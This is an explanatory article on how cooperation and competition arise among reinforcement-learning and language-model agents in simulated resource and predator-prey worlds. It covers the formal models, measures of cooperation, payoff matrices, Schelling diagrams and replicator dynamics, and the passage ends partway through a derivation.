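# How cooperation and competition arise among learning agents in simulated populations

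## What the simulated worlds contain and how their agents learn

Researchers use simulated populations of learning agents to study how cooperation and competition arise. A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour based on what happens to it. A researcher places anywhere from two to many thousands of agents in an artificial world with limited food, usually gives each its own reward for eating, and records what they end up doing. The agents may leave enough food for it to regrow, drive one another away from it, hunt in groups, or eat all the food. The method borrows from game theory, ecology and machine learning.

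*Collective cooperative intelligence*, by Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, defines cooperation as a group's ability to act together voluntarily toward a common interest even when an individual would gain more by being selfish. In older mathematical models, a player chooses directly between cooperating and defecting. In most of the simulated worlds, an agent can instead step, turn, eat or attack, and it has to build any restraint or teamwork from those actions.

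### A world of apples

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a flat grid world with walls, patches of apples and, in several of the experiments, twelve agents. At each step, every agent receives a picture of the squares near it, twenty ahead and ten to either side, and picks one of eight actions: step forward, backward, left or right, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam. Collecting an apple earns a reward. The beam removes any agent in its path from the game for 25 steps. Neither firing the beam nor being hit by it changes an agent's reward directly, but an agent can't collect apples while it is out of the game. After 1,000 steps the episode ends and the world returns to its starting layout, but the agents keep what they have learned.

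Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. For each bare square where an apple can grow, the program counts the apples within two squares of it. The probability that a new apple appears there on each step is 0.1 if there are more than four, 0.05 if there are three or four, and 0.01 if there are one or two. If there are none, nothing grows there again until the episode ends. If the nearby apples stay where they are, a bare square refills after an average of ten steps in a full patch and a hundred in a nearly empty one.

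That rule makes the orchard a common-pool resource, a stock that anyone can harvest and that shrinks for everyone with each harvest. Fisheries and groundwater are the usual real examples. The agent that picks an apple gets all of its value, while the slower regrowth affects everyone who eats from the patch. A lone agent bears all the damage it does, and Perolat and colleagues found that a lone agent did learn to harvest sustainably. As the number of agents rises, each bears a smaller share of the damage it does. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents in a later version of the game and gradually added players. Groups of two to four kept the apples from running out in all five training runs. Groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples, and every agent ended up worse off.

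*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the orchard. It gives the apples colours and stages of ripeness, and hides the rules that connect these to reward and regrowth. Language models control the agents, each of which sees an area of 11 by 11 squares.

### Predators, hunger and birth

Other worlds add a food chain. *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ritz, Ratke and colleagues, 2021) replaces the grid with a continuous surface on which predators chase prey. A predator catches prey by colliding with it, and can starve if it catches too little. A prey animal reproduces when no predator is in view, enough time has passed since its last offspring, and the prey population is below a set limit. Predators cannot reproduce, so their number can only fall.

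Simulations model hunger and birth in several ways. In *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a predator's health declines over time and eating restores it. *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem* (2020) ties the number of births to the current size of each population. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) ties each agent's chance of giving birth to its stored energy and caps the populations at 450 prey and 50 predators. Under this last kind of rule, eating well directly raises an agent's chance of having offspring, which is important when the simulation includes selection.

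### The Markov game

All of these worlds can be modeled as Markov games, in which several agents act at once and their joint actions determine the next state and each agent's reward. A Markov game has N agents and a set S of states; in the orchard, a state records where every agent and apple is. Agent i has a set of actions Aᵢ. A transition function T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) gives the probability that state s turns into state s′ when the agents take the actions a₁ to a_N. A reward function rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) gives agent i its own reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and actions. In most of these worlds, each agent sees only part of the state, its observation oᵢ = O(s, i), which makes the game "partially observable".

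An agent's policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into an action. In symbols, πᵢ(a | oᵢ) is the probability that agent i takes action a on observing oᵢ. What the agent tries to increase is its expected discounted return:

Vᵢ = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here rₜ is the agent's reward at step t, and E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Perolat and colleagues used γ = 0.99 by default, which makes an apple a hundred steps away worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of an apple now. At γ = 0.9 it would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of an apple now, and an agent would have almost no reason to wait for a depleted patch to recover.

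Every agent's actions enter T, so each agent's return depends on the policies of all. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts games into three types by how the agents' rewards align. In the first, all agents share one reward. In the second, their rewards sum to zero, so one gains exactly what another loses. In the third, called mixed-motive, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict. Most of the worlds with limited food are mixed-motive.

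### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Q-learning, one of its standard methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate toward what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

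The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the old estimate. The square bracket holds the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state.

For example, an agent with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 is beside the last apple in a patch and estimates the value of leaving it at 2 (the value estimates here are invented). It leaves the apple and receives no reward, but a second apple grows nearby, and the agent values the best action in this new state at 3. Its new estimate for leaving the apple is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 3) = 2.097. Eating the last apple brings a reward of 1 and leaves a dead patch worth 0, so the estimate for eating settles at 1. Because that is lower than the estimate for leaving the apple, the agent keeps leaving it.

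A second agent then arrives and learns to take whatever the first one leaves. The first agent leaves the apple, finds the patch bare, and updates its estimate for leaving the apple to 0.9 × 2.097 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.887. After eight such losses the estimate has dropped to about 0.90, below the value of eating the apple. The first agent had correctly learned to leave the apple, but the second agent's behavior has made that lesson wrong, even though the apples themselves haven't changed.

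In a small, fixed world with one learner, Q-learning provably converges on the best policy under suitable conditions. With several learners, each one's environment includes the others and changes as they learn, which is the central technical difficulty of the field. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) call the change "endogenous" when it comes from other agents adapting to a learner's policy. In the orchard, for example, the rival learned to take the spare apple because the first agent kept leaving one.

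Most of the experiments still use independent learning, in which each agent learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. One reason is that there are often far too many joint actions to evaluate one by one. Twelve agents with eight actions each have 8¹², or roughly 69 billion, joint actions per step. The other reason is the purpose of the work. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, wanted to know what social effects follow when each agent uses a given learning rule, so the shifting environment was part of what they were modelling. The drawback is that no theorem guarantees a stable outcome, as Ritz and colleagues point out, and one agent's exploration can spoil another's good policy. Du and colleagues cite an argument that a growing population can also help, by pushing learners out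 of habits in which they would otherwise stay stuck.

A table of Q-values is too small for worlds like these, so Leibo et al. and Perolat et al. used neural networks to estimate the values. Ritz et al. and Willis et al. used proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy itself.

### Three ways a population adapts

Learning from reward changes an agent within its lifetime, or within a training run if agents in that world never die. Selection works across generations. Agents that gather more food leave more offspring, which inherit their parent's policy with small mutations, so the mix of policies in the population shifts even if no individual changes. Imitation of successful neighbours has a similar effect. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) treat imitation as the main alternative to reinforcement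 learning in models of cooperation.

Barfuss and colleagues describe a correspondence between selection and reward learning, in which a population with a given mix of types behaves, in idealised form, like one learner with the same mix of actions. The replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average, can describe both. In practice, a reward learner pursues whatever the designer chose to score, whereas selection favours whatever leaves descendants. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* combines the two. Offspring inherit, with mutation, the weights that set how much eating, exertion, the sight of prey and the sight of predators each count towards reward. Each agent then learns during its life to collect that reward.

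The third way to learn came with language models. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers fixed in training, and on its context, the text in front of it. An agent can therefore adapt without changing its weights, by keeping notes or a record of past attempts and reading them before it acts. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared adapting through context and through weights in single agents working through series of related tasks, such as repairing one code library. Keeping past attempts in context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. Information in context takes effect immediately, but space there is limited. Weight updates last without using that space, but they take a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one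 task can hurt another.

Guo and colleagues' agents adapt only through their context. They play under the same hidden rules five times, and between trials they keep only a record of what they have observed, summaries of earlier trials and a short list of lessons in their own words. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) also adapt in context, adjusting to a partner within an episode by reading the history of play, but their weights change slowly from one episode to the next. "Learning" in a study of language-model agents can therefore mean something quite different from what it meant in 2017, and restraint that exists only in an agent's notes disappears if someone deletes them.

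### Social dilemmas

Whatever the method of adaptation, the interesting worlds are those where individual and common interest pull apart. A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent has a reason to defect although all would do better if all cooperated. For two players the standard definition uses four payoffs: R, the reward each gets when both cooperate; P, the punishment each gets when both defect; S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector; and T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator. In the version that Leibo and colleagues adopt, the game is a social dilemma when

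- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being the only one who cooperates;
- 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- and either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Greed is the pull of exploiting a partner who cooperates, and fear is the worry that the partner will not. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the three classic games with these numbers:

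| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does. In the Stag Hunt, an agent does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates, so its only reason to defect is doubt that the other player will. In Chicken, an agent does best by defecting if the other player cooperates, but by cooperating if the other player defects, because mutual defection is the worst result for both.

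When agents gather apples or hunt prey, cooperating is a course of behaviour made up of many actions. Leibo and colleagues call a dilemma between such courses of behaviour a sequential social dilemma. To find its payoffs in a fruit-collecting game, Gathering, and a hunting game, Wolfpack, they classed trained policies as cooperative or defecting, played them against each other, and entered the average returns as R, S, T and P. Cooperativeness in such games comes in degrees, so researchers have to choose a cut-off, such as how often an agent may fire its beam and still count as peaceful. With more than two agents, fear and greed depend on how many others cooperate. Guo and colleagues define fear as present if defecting brings a higher return than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed as present if it does so when many do.

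### What "emergent" means

Researchers often describe cooperation in these worlds as emergent. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) finds the word hard to define because so many fields use it in their own way, often including the observer's surprise in the meaning. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a complex whole that none of its parts exhibits when viewed individually. A simulated world allows a simpler test: a behaviour is emergent if nobody wrote it into the rules or the rewards. Unlike surprise, this test doesn't depend on the observer, because anyone can read the reward function.

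The beam in the orchard passes this test. Perolat and colleagues gave no reward for firing it, and the agents still learned to use it on rivals when apples were short. It is often less clear whether cooperative hunting passes. Ritz and colleagues give a reward of 10 for each catch and split it evenly, so that each of n predators within a set distance receives 10/n. *Aquarium* (2024), a software framework for predator-prey experiments, includes the same split. Because the split is automatic, predators can't learn to share their catch or refuse to. A bystander within the set distance receives as much as the predator that made the catch. Predators can still learn whether to hunt together. Two that always hunt side by side each receive 5 per catch, so they gain only if together they catch more than twice as much as one would alone. Wolfpack goes further and can reward closeness directly, by giving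 each wolf more when its partner is near.

The same reading applies to restraint and breeding. Ritz and colleagues' predators receive no reward for sparing prey, so they must learn to wait for the herd to recover. But the prey breed only when no predator is in view, which favours predators that keep their distance. One version of the 2020 ecosystem gives an agent a reward of 4 for producing offspring and a predator a reward of 1 for a catch, so agents that learn to reproduce there are learning what the designer rewarded.

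### Which behaviours spread, and whether anyone survives

A behaviour's share of a population can rise while the population shrinks. Suppose a world holds 60 cooperators and 40 defectors, and a famine leaves 20 cooperators and 30 defectors. The defectors' share has risen from 40% to 60%, although a quarter of them have died and the population has halved. An observer who tracks only shares would see defection spreading but miss the population's collapse.

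A world's design determines which of these outcomes a study can observe. In the 2017 orchard, agents never die, so only the apples can run out, and "spreading" can only mean that agents change their policies. Ritz and colleagues' predators can die out but cannot multiply. Only in worlds with both death and inheritance can a policy spread by leaving more descendants, and its success there can destroy the food supply it depends on. Even without births, a policy can spread whether or not the food supply lasts. In the 2017 orchard, the apples lasted longer as aggression spread, because agents knocked out by the beam were not eating. Guo and colleagues' language models often earned more as they worked out the hidden rules, but every team still exhausted the orchard in the end.

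## How cooperation, competition and stability are measured

When an agent learns alone, a rising return means it is getting better at its task. In a group, an agent's return can also rise because it has driven its rivals away, or because the others have started leaving more food. Returns can also fall for every agent while all of them become more skilled. In the 2017 orchard, agents that had learned to harvest quickly collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can describe a group of learning agents, so they track four separate measures.

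### Four measures of a group

An episode has N agents and lasts T steps. Rᵢ is the sum of agent i's rewards over the episode, and E[…] is again the average over chance events.

- Efficiency = E[ (R₁ + … + R_N) / T ], the group's total reward per step.
- Equality = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣᵢRᵢ), which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality.
- Sustainability = E[ (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ ], where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i collects a reward.
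- Peace = E[ NT − ΣᵢΣₜ Iᵢ(t) ] / T, where Iᵢ(t) is 1 if agent i is out of the game at step t and 0 otherwise. This is the average number of agents in play.

Suppose three agents earn 10, 10 and 40. The double sum in the equality formula compares every agent with every other in both directions. Four comparisons give a difference of 30 and the other two give 0, so the sum is 120. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 60 = 360, and equality is 1 − 120/360 = 0.67. If one agent earned everything, equality would be 0.33, because the minimum for N agents is 1/N rather than 0.

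Equality ignores how much agents earn in total. Three agents that each earn a reward of 1 get the maximum equality score of 1, even if they are close to starving. The measure is also erratic when food is short. If three agents eat two apples, equality is 0.67 when two agents get one each and 0.33 when one agent gets both. In the OpenSocialJax experiments, Guo and colleagues warn that the Gini coefficient is less reliable when agents eat few apples.

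Sustainability is measured as the average step at which agents collect rewards. In a 1,000-step episode, agents that eat all the food at an even rate during the first half score about 250, while agents that eat at an even rate throughout score about 500. The measure depends on when agents eat, not how much, so a group that ate one apple each at step 900 would score 900. Guo and colleagues measure collapse more directly, by the step at which the last apple disappears.

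In a group of twelve agents, peace is 12 when no agent is hit. If agents land 48 hits in an episode and each hit removes its target for 25 steps, the group loses 1,200 of its 12,000 agent-steps, and peace falls to 10.8. Shots that miss don't count. Peace can fall while efficiency and sustainability rise, as happened in the orchard, so reading any of the four measures alone is risky.

### Counting what agents do

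The four measures describe results. To find out how a group reached those results, researchers also count actions, such as shots fired, and record details of events, such as the number of hunters present at each kill.

Leibo and colleagues calculate an agent's attack rate by dividing its number of shots by the time during which both agents were in play. Dividing by total time could make an aggressive agent look peaceful if it kept its rival out of the game. Suppose an agent fires 40 shots in 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.04 per step. If its early shots kept its only rival out for 800 of those steps, it fired all 40 in the 200 steps when the rival was in play, a rate of 0.2.

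For hunting, Leibo and colleagues measure cooperation as the average number of wolves close enough to share in each capture. With two wolves, this ranges from 1, if each always hunts alone, to 2, if they always hunt together. The average is the same whether the wolves travel as a pair or one finds the prey and waits for its partner, and the researchers saw both behaviors.

A simple measure of herding is the share of animals with another of their kind within a set distance. This share should be compared with the share expected by chance. If 100 animals stand at random on a grid of 50 by 50 squares whose edges wrap around, about 62% of them will have a neighbour within two squares, so a score of 65% in that world would be almost no evidence of herding.

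A score far above chance isn't evidence of cooperation. *Co-Evolution of Predator-Prey Ecosystems by Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work in which simulated prey flocked although each one optimised only its own behaviour. An animal may join a herd just to put others between itself and the predator. To distinguish this from cooperation, a researcher has to check whether the herd as a whole loses fewer members, or whether the animals in the middle are safer because those at the edge are caught instead.

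In one of the OpenSocialJax games, apples grow only if agents clean a river. Guo and colleagues measure how agents divide this labour by calculating an "effective number of cleaners", 1/Σᵢsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. If five agents clean equally, the score is 5. If one agent does 60% of the work and the other four do 10% each, the score is 1/(0.36 + 0.04) = 2.5. The score may fall because some agents have begun to free-ride or because the team has specialised. To tell which, Guo and colleagues also look at the total amount of cleaning, which drops if agents are free-riding but stays steady if they have specialised.

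*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine social-dilemma games, defines a separate behavioural measure for each game. For the orchards, it is the number of apples left on the map, which indicates cooperation as long as agents want apples. Agents trained to be altruistic, through a penalty that grew as an agent's earnings rose relative to the others' average, left about 38 apples in the open orchard, compared with 24 for agents trained on a common reward. By this measure the altruistic agents were more cooperative, but their return was only 255, compared with 420, because they left apples they could safely have eaten.

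### Sorting policies into cooperators and defectors

Leibo and colleagues classify policies by attack rate, using two thresholds. A policy below the lower threshold is cooperative, one above the upper threshold is defecting, and one in between is neither. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.15 shots per step, for instance, a policy that fires 0.1 shots per step is excluded from the analysis, however common it is.

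Researchers often classify policies as cooperative or uncooperative by how they produced them. Leibo and colleagues took their peaceful policies from worlds with plentiful apples or short time-outs, and their aggressive ones from worlds with scarce apples and long time-outs. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) made free-riders by changing a river-cleaning game so that some agents could not clean. In SocialJax, cooperators are agents trained on a common reward, and defectors are agents trained on their own.

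These methods can give the same label to very different behaviour. The defectors that Willis and colleagues trained for their river game cleaned the river, but they typically waited until it was dirtier than the cooperators would have allowed. Results about these defectors may not hold for defectors that can't clean at all.

### Building an empirical payoff matrix

With two players and two sets of policies, the procedure is as follows.

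1. Draw a policy for each player at random from the cooperative or the defecting set.
2. Let the two play an episode against each other, without further learning.
3. Record each player's return in the table cell for that combination.
4. Repeat for all the combinations until the averages settle.
5. Check the averages against the social dilemma conditions.

Suppose the averages come out like this (the numbers are invented):

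| Player's policy | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 60 | 20 |
| Defect | 75 | 35 |

R = 60, S = 20, T = 75 and P = 35. Mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited, and 2R = 120 is more than T + S = 95. Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both 15, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A table like this models the simulated world, which is itself a model. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, point out that it can differ from the full game because its entries are averages of noisy samples and it covers only the policies that someone thought to include.

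The second limitation affects any claim about equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no player can gain by switching alone. A combination's regret is the most that any player could gain by such a switch, so an equilibrium has a regret of zero. In the table, mutual cooperation has a regret of 15, since a player who switches to defection earns 75 instead of 60. Mutual defection has a regret of 0. Suppose that more training produces a third policy, which dodges attacks and earns 45 against a defector. The regret of mutual defection rises to 10, which shows that mutual defection was never an equilibrium of the full game. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, guard against this by also measuring regret against a fixed set of policies from separate training runs.

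The table also leaves out how hard each policy is to learn, as if players could simply choose one. Leibo and colleagues found that this difficulty could differ greatly between two games with the same kind of table.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

With more than two players, the table soon becomes unwieldy. Twelve agents with two policies each can combine in 4,096 ways, but if the agents are interchangeable, only the number of cooperators matters, which leaves 13 cases. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots what one agent earns by cooperating and by defecting as the number of other cooperators rises. Researchers draw it by running many episodes for each mix of cooperators and defectors. Willis and colleagues ran 225, and SocialJax used 30.

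Here is an invented diagram, written as a table, for five agents by a river:

| Other agents cleaning | Return from cleaning | Return from not cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 | 14 | 20 |

The equilibrium is two cleaners, because no agent can then earn more by switching. A cleaner who stopped would go from 9 to 8, and an idle agent who started would go from 15 to 12. With no cleaners, each agent earns 2 and could earn 4 by starting to clean. With one cleaner, an idle agent could raise its return from 8 to 9 by cleaning too.

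The best outcome for the group is the one with the highest total return. With two cleaners earning 9 each and three idle agents earning 15 each, the total is 63. It rises to 72 with three cleaners and 76 with four, then falls to 70 with five. Four cleaners is therefore best for the group, but each of the four could gain by stopping.

This river is a social dilemma under one definition but not another. It meets Hughes and colleagues' conditions, because agents do better when all of them clean than when none do, and an agent gains by defecting when most others cooperate. Willis and colleagues also require that the total reward rise whenever an agent switches to cooperation, but here the fifth cleaner lowers it. They excluded one of their own games because its total reward was highest with one defector.

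Schelling diagrams can also show how many agents must cooperate before cooperating benefits them. Du and colleagues call this number the minimum viable coalition size, and note that a dilemma with a larger minimum generally takes more coordination to resolve. In the invented example the minimum is one, since a lone cleaner earns more than it would if everyone were idle. In SocialJax's river game, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, so one or two cleaners would gain nothing from their effort.

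A diagram applies only to the policies used to draw it. Perolat and colleagues drew diagrams early and late in training and found different incentives, because the agents' policies had changed.

### Testing whether a policy can invade

Whether a rare type can spread also matters in a population with inheritance or imitation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes evolutionary stability as a population's robustness to disturbances in its mix of policies, rather than a fact about one agent's incentives. A policy is evolutionarily stable if a small fraction of agents with a different policy can't invade.

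The payoff matrix gives a first estimate of whether a rare strategy will spread. In a population of 5% defectors and 95% cooperators, paired at random, the invented payoffs above give a cooperator 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 20 = 58 on average and a defector 0.95 × 75 + 0.05 × 35 = 73. If agents have offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the defectors' share grows from 5% to 6.2% in one generation. If instead 5% of agents cooperate and the rest defect, cooperators earn 22 on average and defectors earn 37, so the cooperators' share shrinks.

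In a spatial world, agents don't meet at random, so stability has to be tested in the simulation itself. The researcher lets a population settle, adds a few agents of another type, and follows their share over many generations. The researcher has to repeat the whole test many times, because a few newcomers can easily die out by chance.

How many times depends on the chance that a newcomer's descendants take over the whole population, which *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) calls the fixation probability. *α-Rank* (2019), a method for ranking policies, assumes that new types are so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears. For a population of m agents, the probability is then

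ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔf)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔf))

where Δf is the newcomer's advantage in payoff and α is the strength of selection. If the newcomer has no advantage, ρ is 1/m, or 2% in a population of 50. If αΔf is 0.1, it is 9.6%. So even a newcomer with a real advantage would fail in about nine runs out of ten, and a single failed invasion is very weak evidence that a population is stable.

Where agents can't reproduce, a researcher can still replace one or two of them and compare returns. Guo and colleagues did something similar by putting a cooperative language model among four others. This kind of test shows whether a lone cooperator does well, but not whether its type would spread.

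### Populations that grow and shrink

When agents are born and die, the first thing to record is whether each species survives. A species' extinction time is the step at which its last member dies. Some runs end before that happens, and leaving them out makes the average extinction time too low. Suppose a researcher runs a world ten times for 20,000 steps, and the predators die out in four runs, after 3,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 10,000 steps. The average of those four is 6,000, but in the other six runs the predators lasted more than three times as long. It is more informative to report that the predators survived to step 20,000 in 60% of runs.

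Ten runs give only a rough estimate, however. If the population survives in six of them, the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Even if it survives in all ten, the true extinction rate could plausibly be as high as a quarter.

For populations that last, the usual measure of fluctuation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A herd that averages 1,000 animals with a standard deviation of 300 scores 0.3. The lowest count is also worth reporting, because a population that often falls to a handful of animals is in danger whatever its average. Comparisons have to use worlds of the same size, because size can affect stability. Wang, Cheng and Wang (2019), in *Deep-Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Evolution in a Predator–Prey System*, note that their ecosystem became more stable as they enlarged the grid. Smaller swings aren't always a good sign. When both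 species in that study learned together, their numbers swung less but also fell.

Predator numbers typically rise and fall some time after prey numbers do. *Metacognition as a Consequence of Competing Evolutionary Time Scales* gives the standard equation for predators, in which x is the number of prey and y the number of predators:

dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here δ sets how fast predators turn prey into offspring, and γ is the predators' death rate. The predator population grows whenever the prey population x is greater than γ/δ, so it keeps growing after the prey have peaked and stops only when they have fallen to γ/δ. In small, regular cycles, predators peak a quarter of a cycle after the prey.

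To measure the lag in a simulation, a researcher shifts one series of counts against the other and finds the shift that gives the strongest correlation. If prey peak every 400 steps and predators peak 100 steps after them, the correlation is strongest at a shift of 100 steps. But each predator peak also comes 300 steps before the next prey peak, so correlation alone can't show which species is driving the other. Cycles in simulations also change length as agents learn. Park and colleagues mention wavelet analysis, which can follow a cycle as its length changes and which ecologists have used to relate predator and prey numbers.

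### Seeds and controls

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It can determine where agents begin, what they try first and how their neural networks are set up, so the same world can have opposite outcomes under different seeds. Averaging across seeds can hide this difference. In one setting of the orchard, Willis and colleagues' five seeds had a mean total reward of 208 and a standard deviation of 231. Two seeds at 475 and three at 30 would give the same mean and a similar spread, but two groups would have kept their orchard, three would have destroyed it, and none would have earned close to 208. Plotting each seed separately would show such a split.

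Running more episodes doesn't make up for having few seeds, because a general claim depends more on the number of training runs. Willis and colleagues ran 225 episodes per mix, which gives precise returns for the policies they tested, but each orchard diagram used cooperators from one training run and defectors from another. Guo and colleagues used three seeds for each language model in each game. Wang and colleagues reported single runs, including two in which the predators died out, so it is hard to know how much those extinctions were due to chance.

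Controls help to identify causes. The simplest is to switch off the suspected mechanism. Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam and found that the orchard was depleted sooner. Wang and colleagues compared worlds in which neither species learned, only one did, or both did.

Another control is to freeze the policies, so that agents use what they have learned but stop learning. Any later change in population size must then come from births, deaths and chance. Wang and colleagues put frozen networks into an ecosystem that had been running for 1,500 steps with animals that moved at random. Both species grew in number when they used networks from the run in which they had learned together, although both had declined during that training. The finished policies alone therefore can't explain the decline, and learning against a changing opponent probably contributed to it.

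### How strong is the dilemma?

Most of these tools show whether a dilemma exists. Willis and colleagues proposed a measure of how hard it is to resolve. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that its new reward is

Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

The self-interest level, s*, is the largest fraction of their own rewards that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. A lower level means a harder dilemma. In the invented payoff matrix, an agent that keeps a fraction s of its reward and defects against a cooperator gets 75s + 20(1 − s), or 20 + 55s. Cooperating would give it 60, which is more as long as s is below about 0.73. The limit is the same against a defecting partner, so the two agents could keep almost 73% of their own rewards and still have a reason to cooperate.

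A simulated world has no formula to solve for s*, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They first trained each agent on its own reward alone, which gave selfish habits time to form, and then lowered s in steps, training for 9,000 episodes with five seeds at each step. Their estimate of s* was the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they had seen. For seven agents, it was between 0.29 and 0.33 in the orchard and between 0.25 and 0.29 in the river game. At 0.29, each agent values an apple collected by another agent at about 40% of one it collects itself.

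The estimate depends on the agents' starting point, the map, the learning method and the cut-off. When Willis and colleagues began with agents that had only ever played alone, slightly more selfish agents also learned to cooperate, though more slowly. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues looked for the least sharing that reached 95% of the best return. In their open orchard, agents had to value others' apples as much as their own. Valuing them at 75% gave a return of 393 against 420 and just missed the cut-off.

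The method can also show that an apparent conflict of interest isn't real. In a mushroom-gathering game, agents trained on their own rewards mostly ate the mushrooms that benefited only themselves. Sharing rewards didn't help, and a Schelling diagram showed that agents generally earned more by eating the mushrooms that benefited everyone. Those mushrooms grew back as more of the same kind, which benefited everyone again when others ate them. The agents hadn't learned to choose them because this later reward came too late for the learning algorithm to connect it with the choice. Willis and colleagues fixed the problem by starting with one player and adding the others gradually.

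## What mathematical models of learning populations predict

Willis and colleagues needed thousands of training episodes to estimate how selfish agents could be before one simulated orchard failed. A researcher can work out this kind of threshold on paper for a model with two actions and four payoffs. Such models give exact conditions under which cooperation lasts, but their assumptions, such as an unlimited population, very slow learning, or cooperation that takes a single action, hold only roughly in a simulated world.

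### Why defectors win when agents meet at random

Suppose that a very large population contains a share x of cooperators and a share 1 − x of defectors. Agents meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A cooperator earns 3 if it meets another cooperator and 0 otherwise, while a defector earns 5 or 1. Their average payoffs are

f_C = 3x

f_D = 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

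Defectors therefore earn 1 + x more than cooperators, where x is the fraction of the population that cooperates. The gap is 1.1 when a tenth of the population cooperates and 1.9 when nine tenths do. Cooperators earn less than defectors at every mix.

To see how the shares change, suppose that each type multiplies at a rate equal to its payoff. The number of cooperators then grows at rate f_C and the whole population at the average rate f̄ = x f_C + (1 − x) f_D. The cooperators' share changes according to the difference between the two:

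dx/dt = x(f_C − f̄) = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D) = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)

Under the replicator equation for the game, cooperators fall from 90% of the population to 10% in about three units of time, and the average payoff falls from 2.89 to 1.29. *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) concludes more generally that natural selection in a well-mixed population constantly lowers average fitness.

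Because the size of the population has dropped out, the equation can predict which behaviour spreads, but not whether anyone survives.

### From the replicator equation to Q-learning

A single agent that learns from reward can follow almost the same equation. Suppose that it keeps an estimate Q_C of what cooperating is worth and an estimate Q_D for defecting, and picks between them by a softmax rule:

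x = e^(Q_C/τ) / (e^(Q_C/τ) + e^(Q_D/τ))

Here x is the agent's own probability of cooperating, and the temperature τ sets how much it explores. The agent picks almost at random when τ is high and nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate when τ is low. The rule is equivalent to ln(x/(1 − x)) = (Q_C − Q_D)/τ, so the log-odds of cooperating are proportional to the gap between the estimates.

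If both estimates move towards the actions' average payoffs at learning rate α, and the partner learns in the same way, the probability of cooperating changes as follows:

dx/dt = (α/τ) x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D) + α x(1 − x) ln((1 − x)/x)

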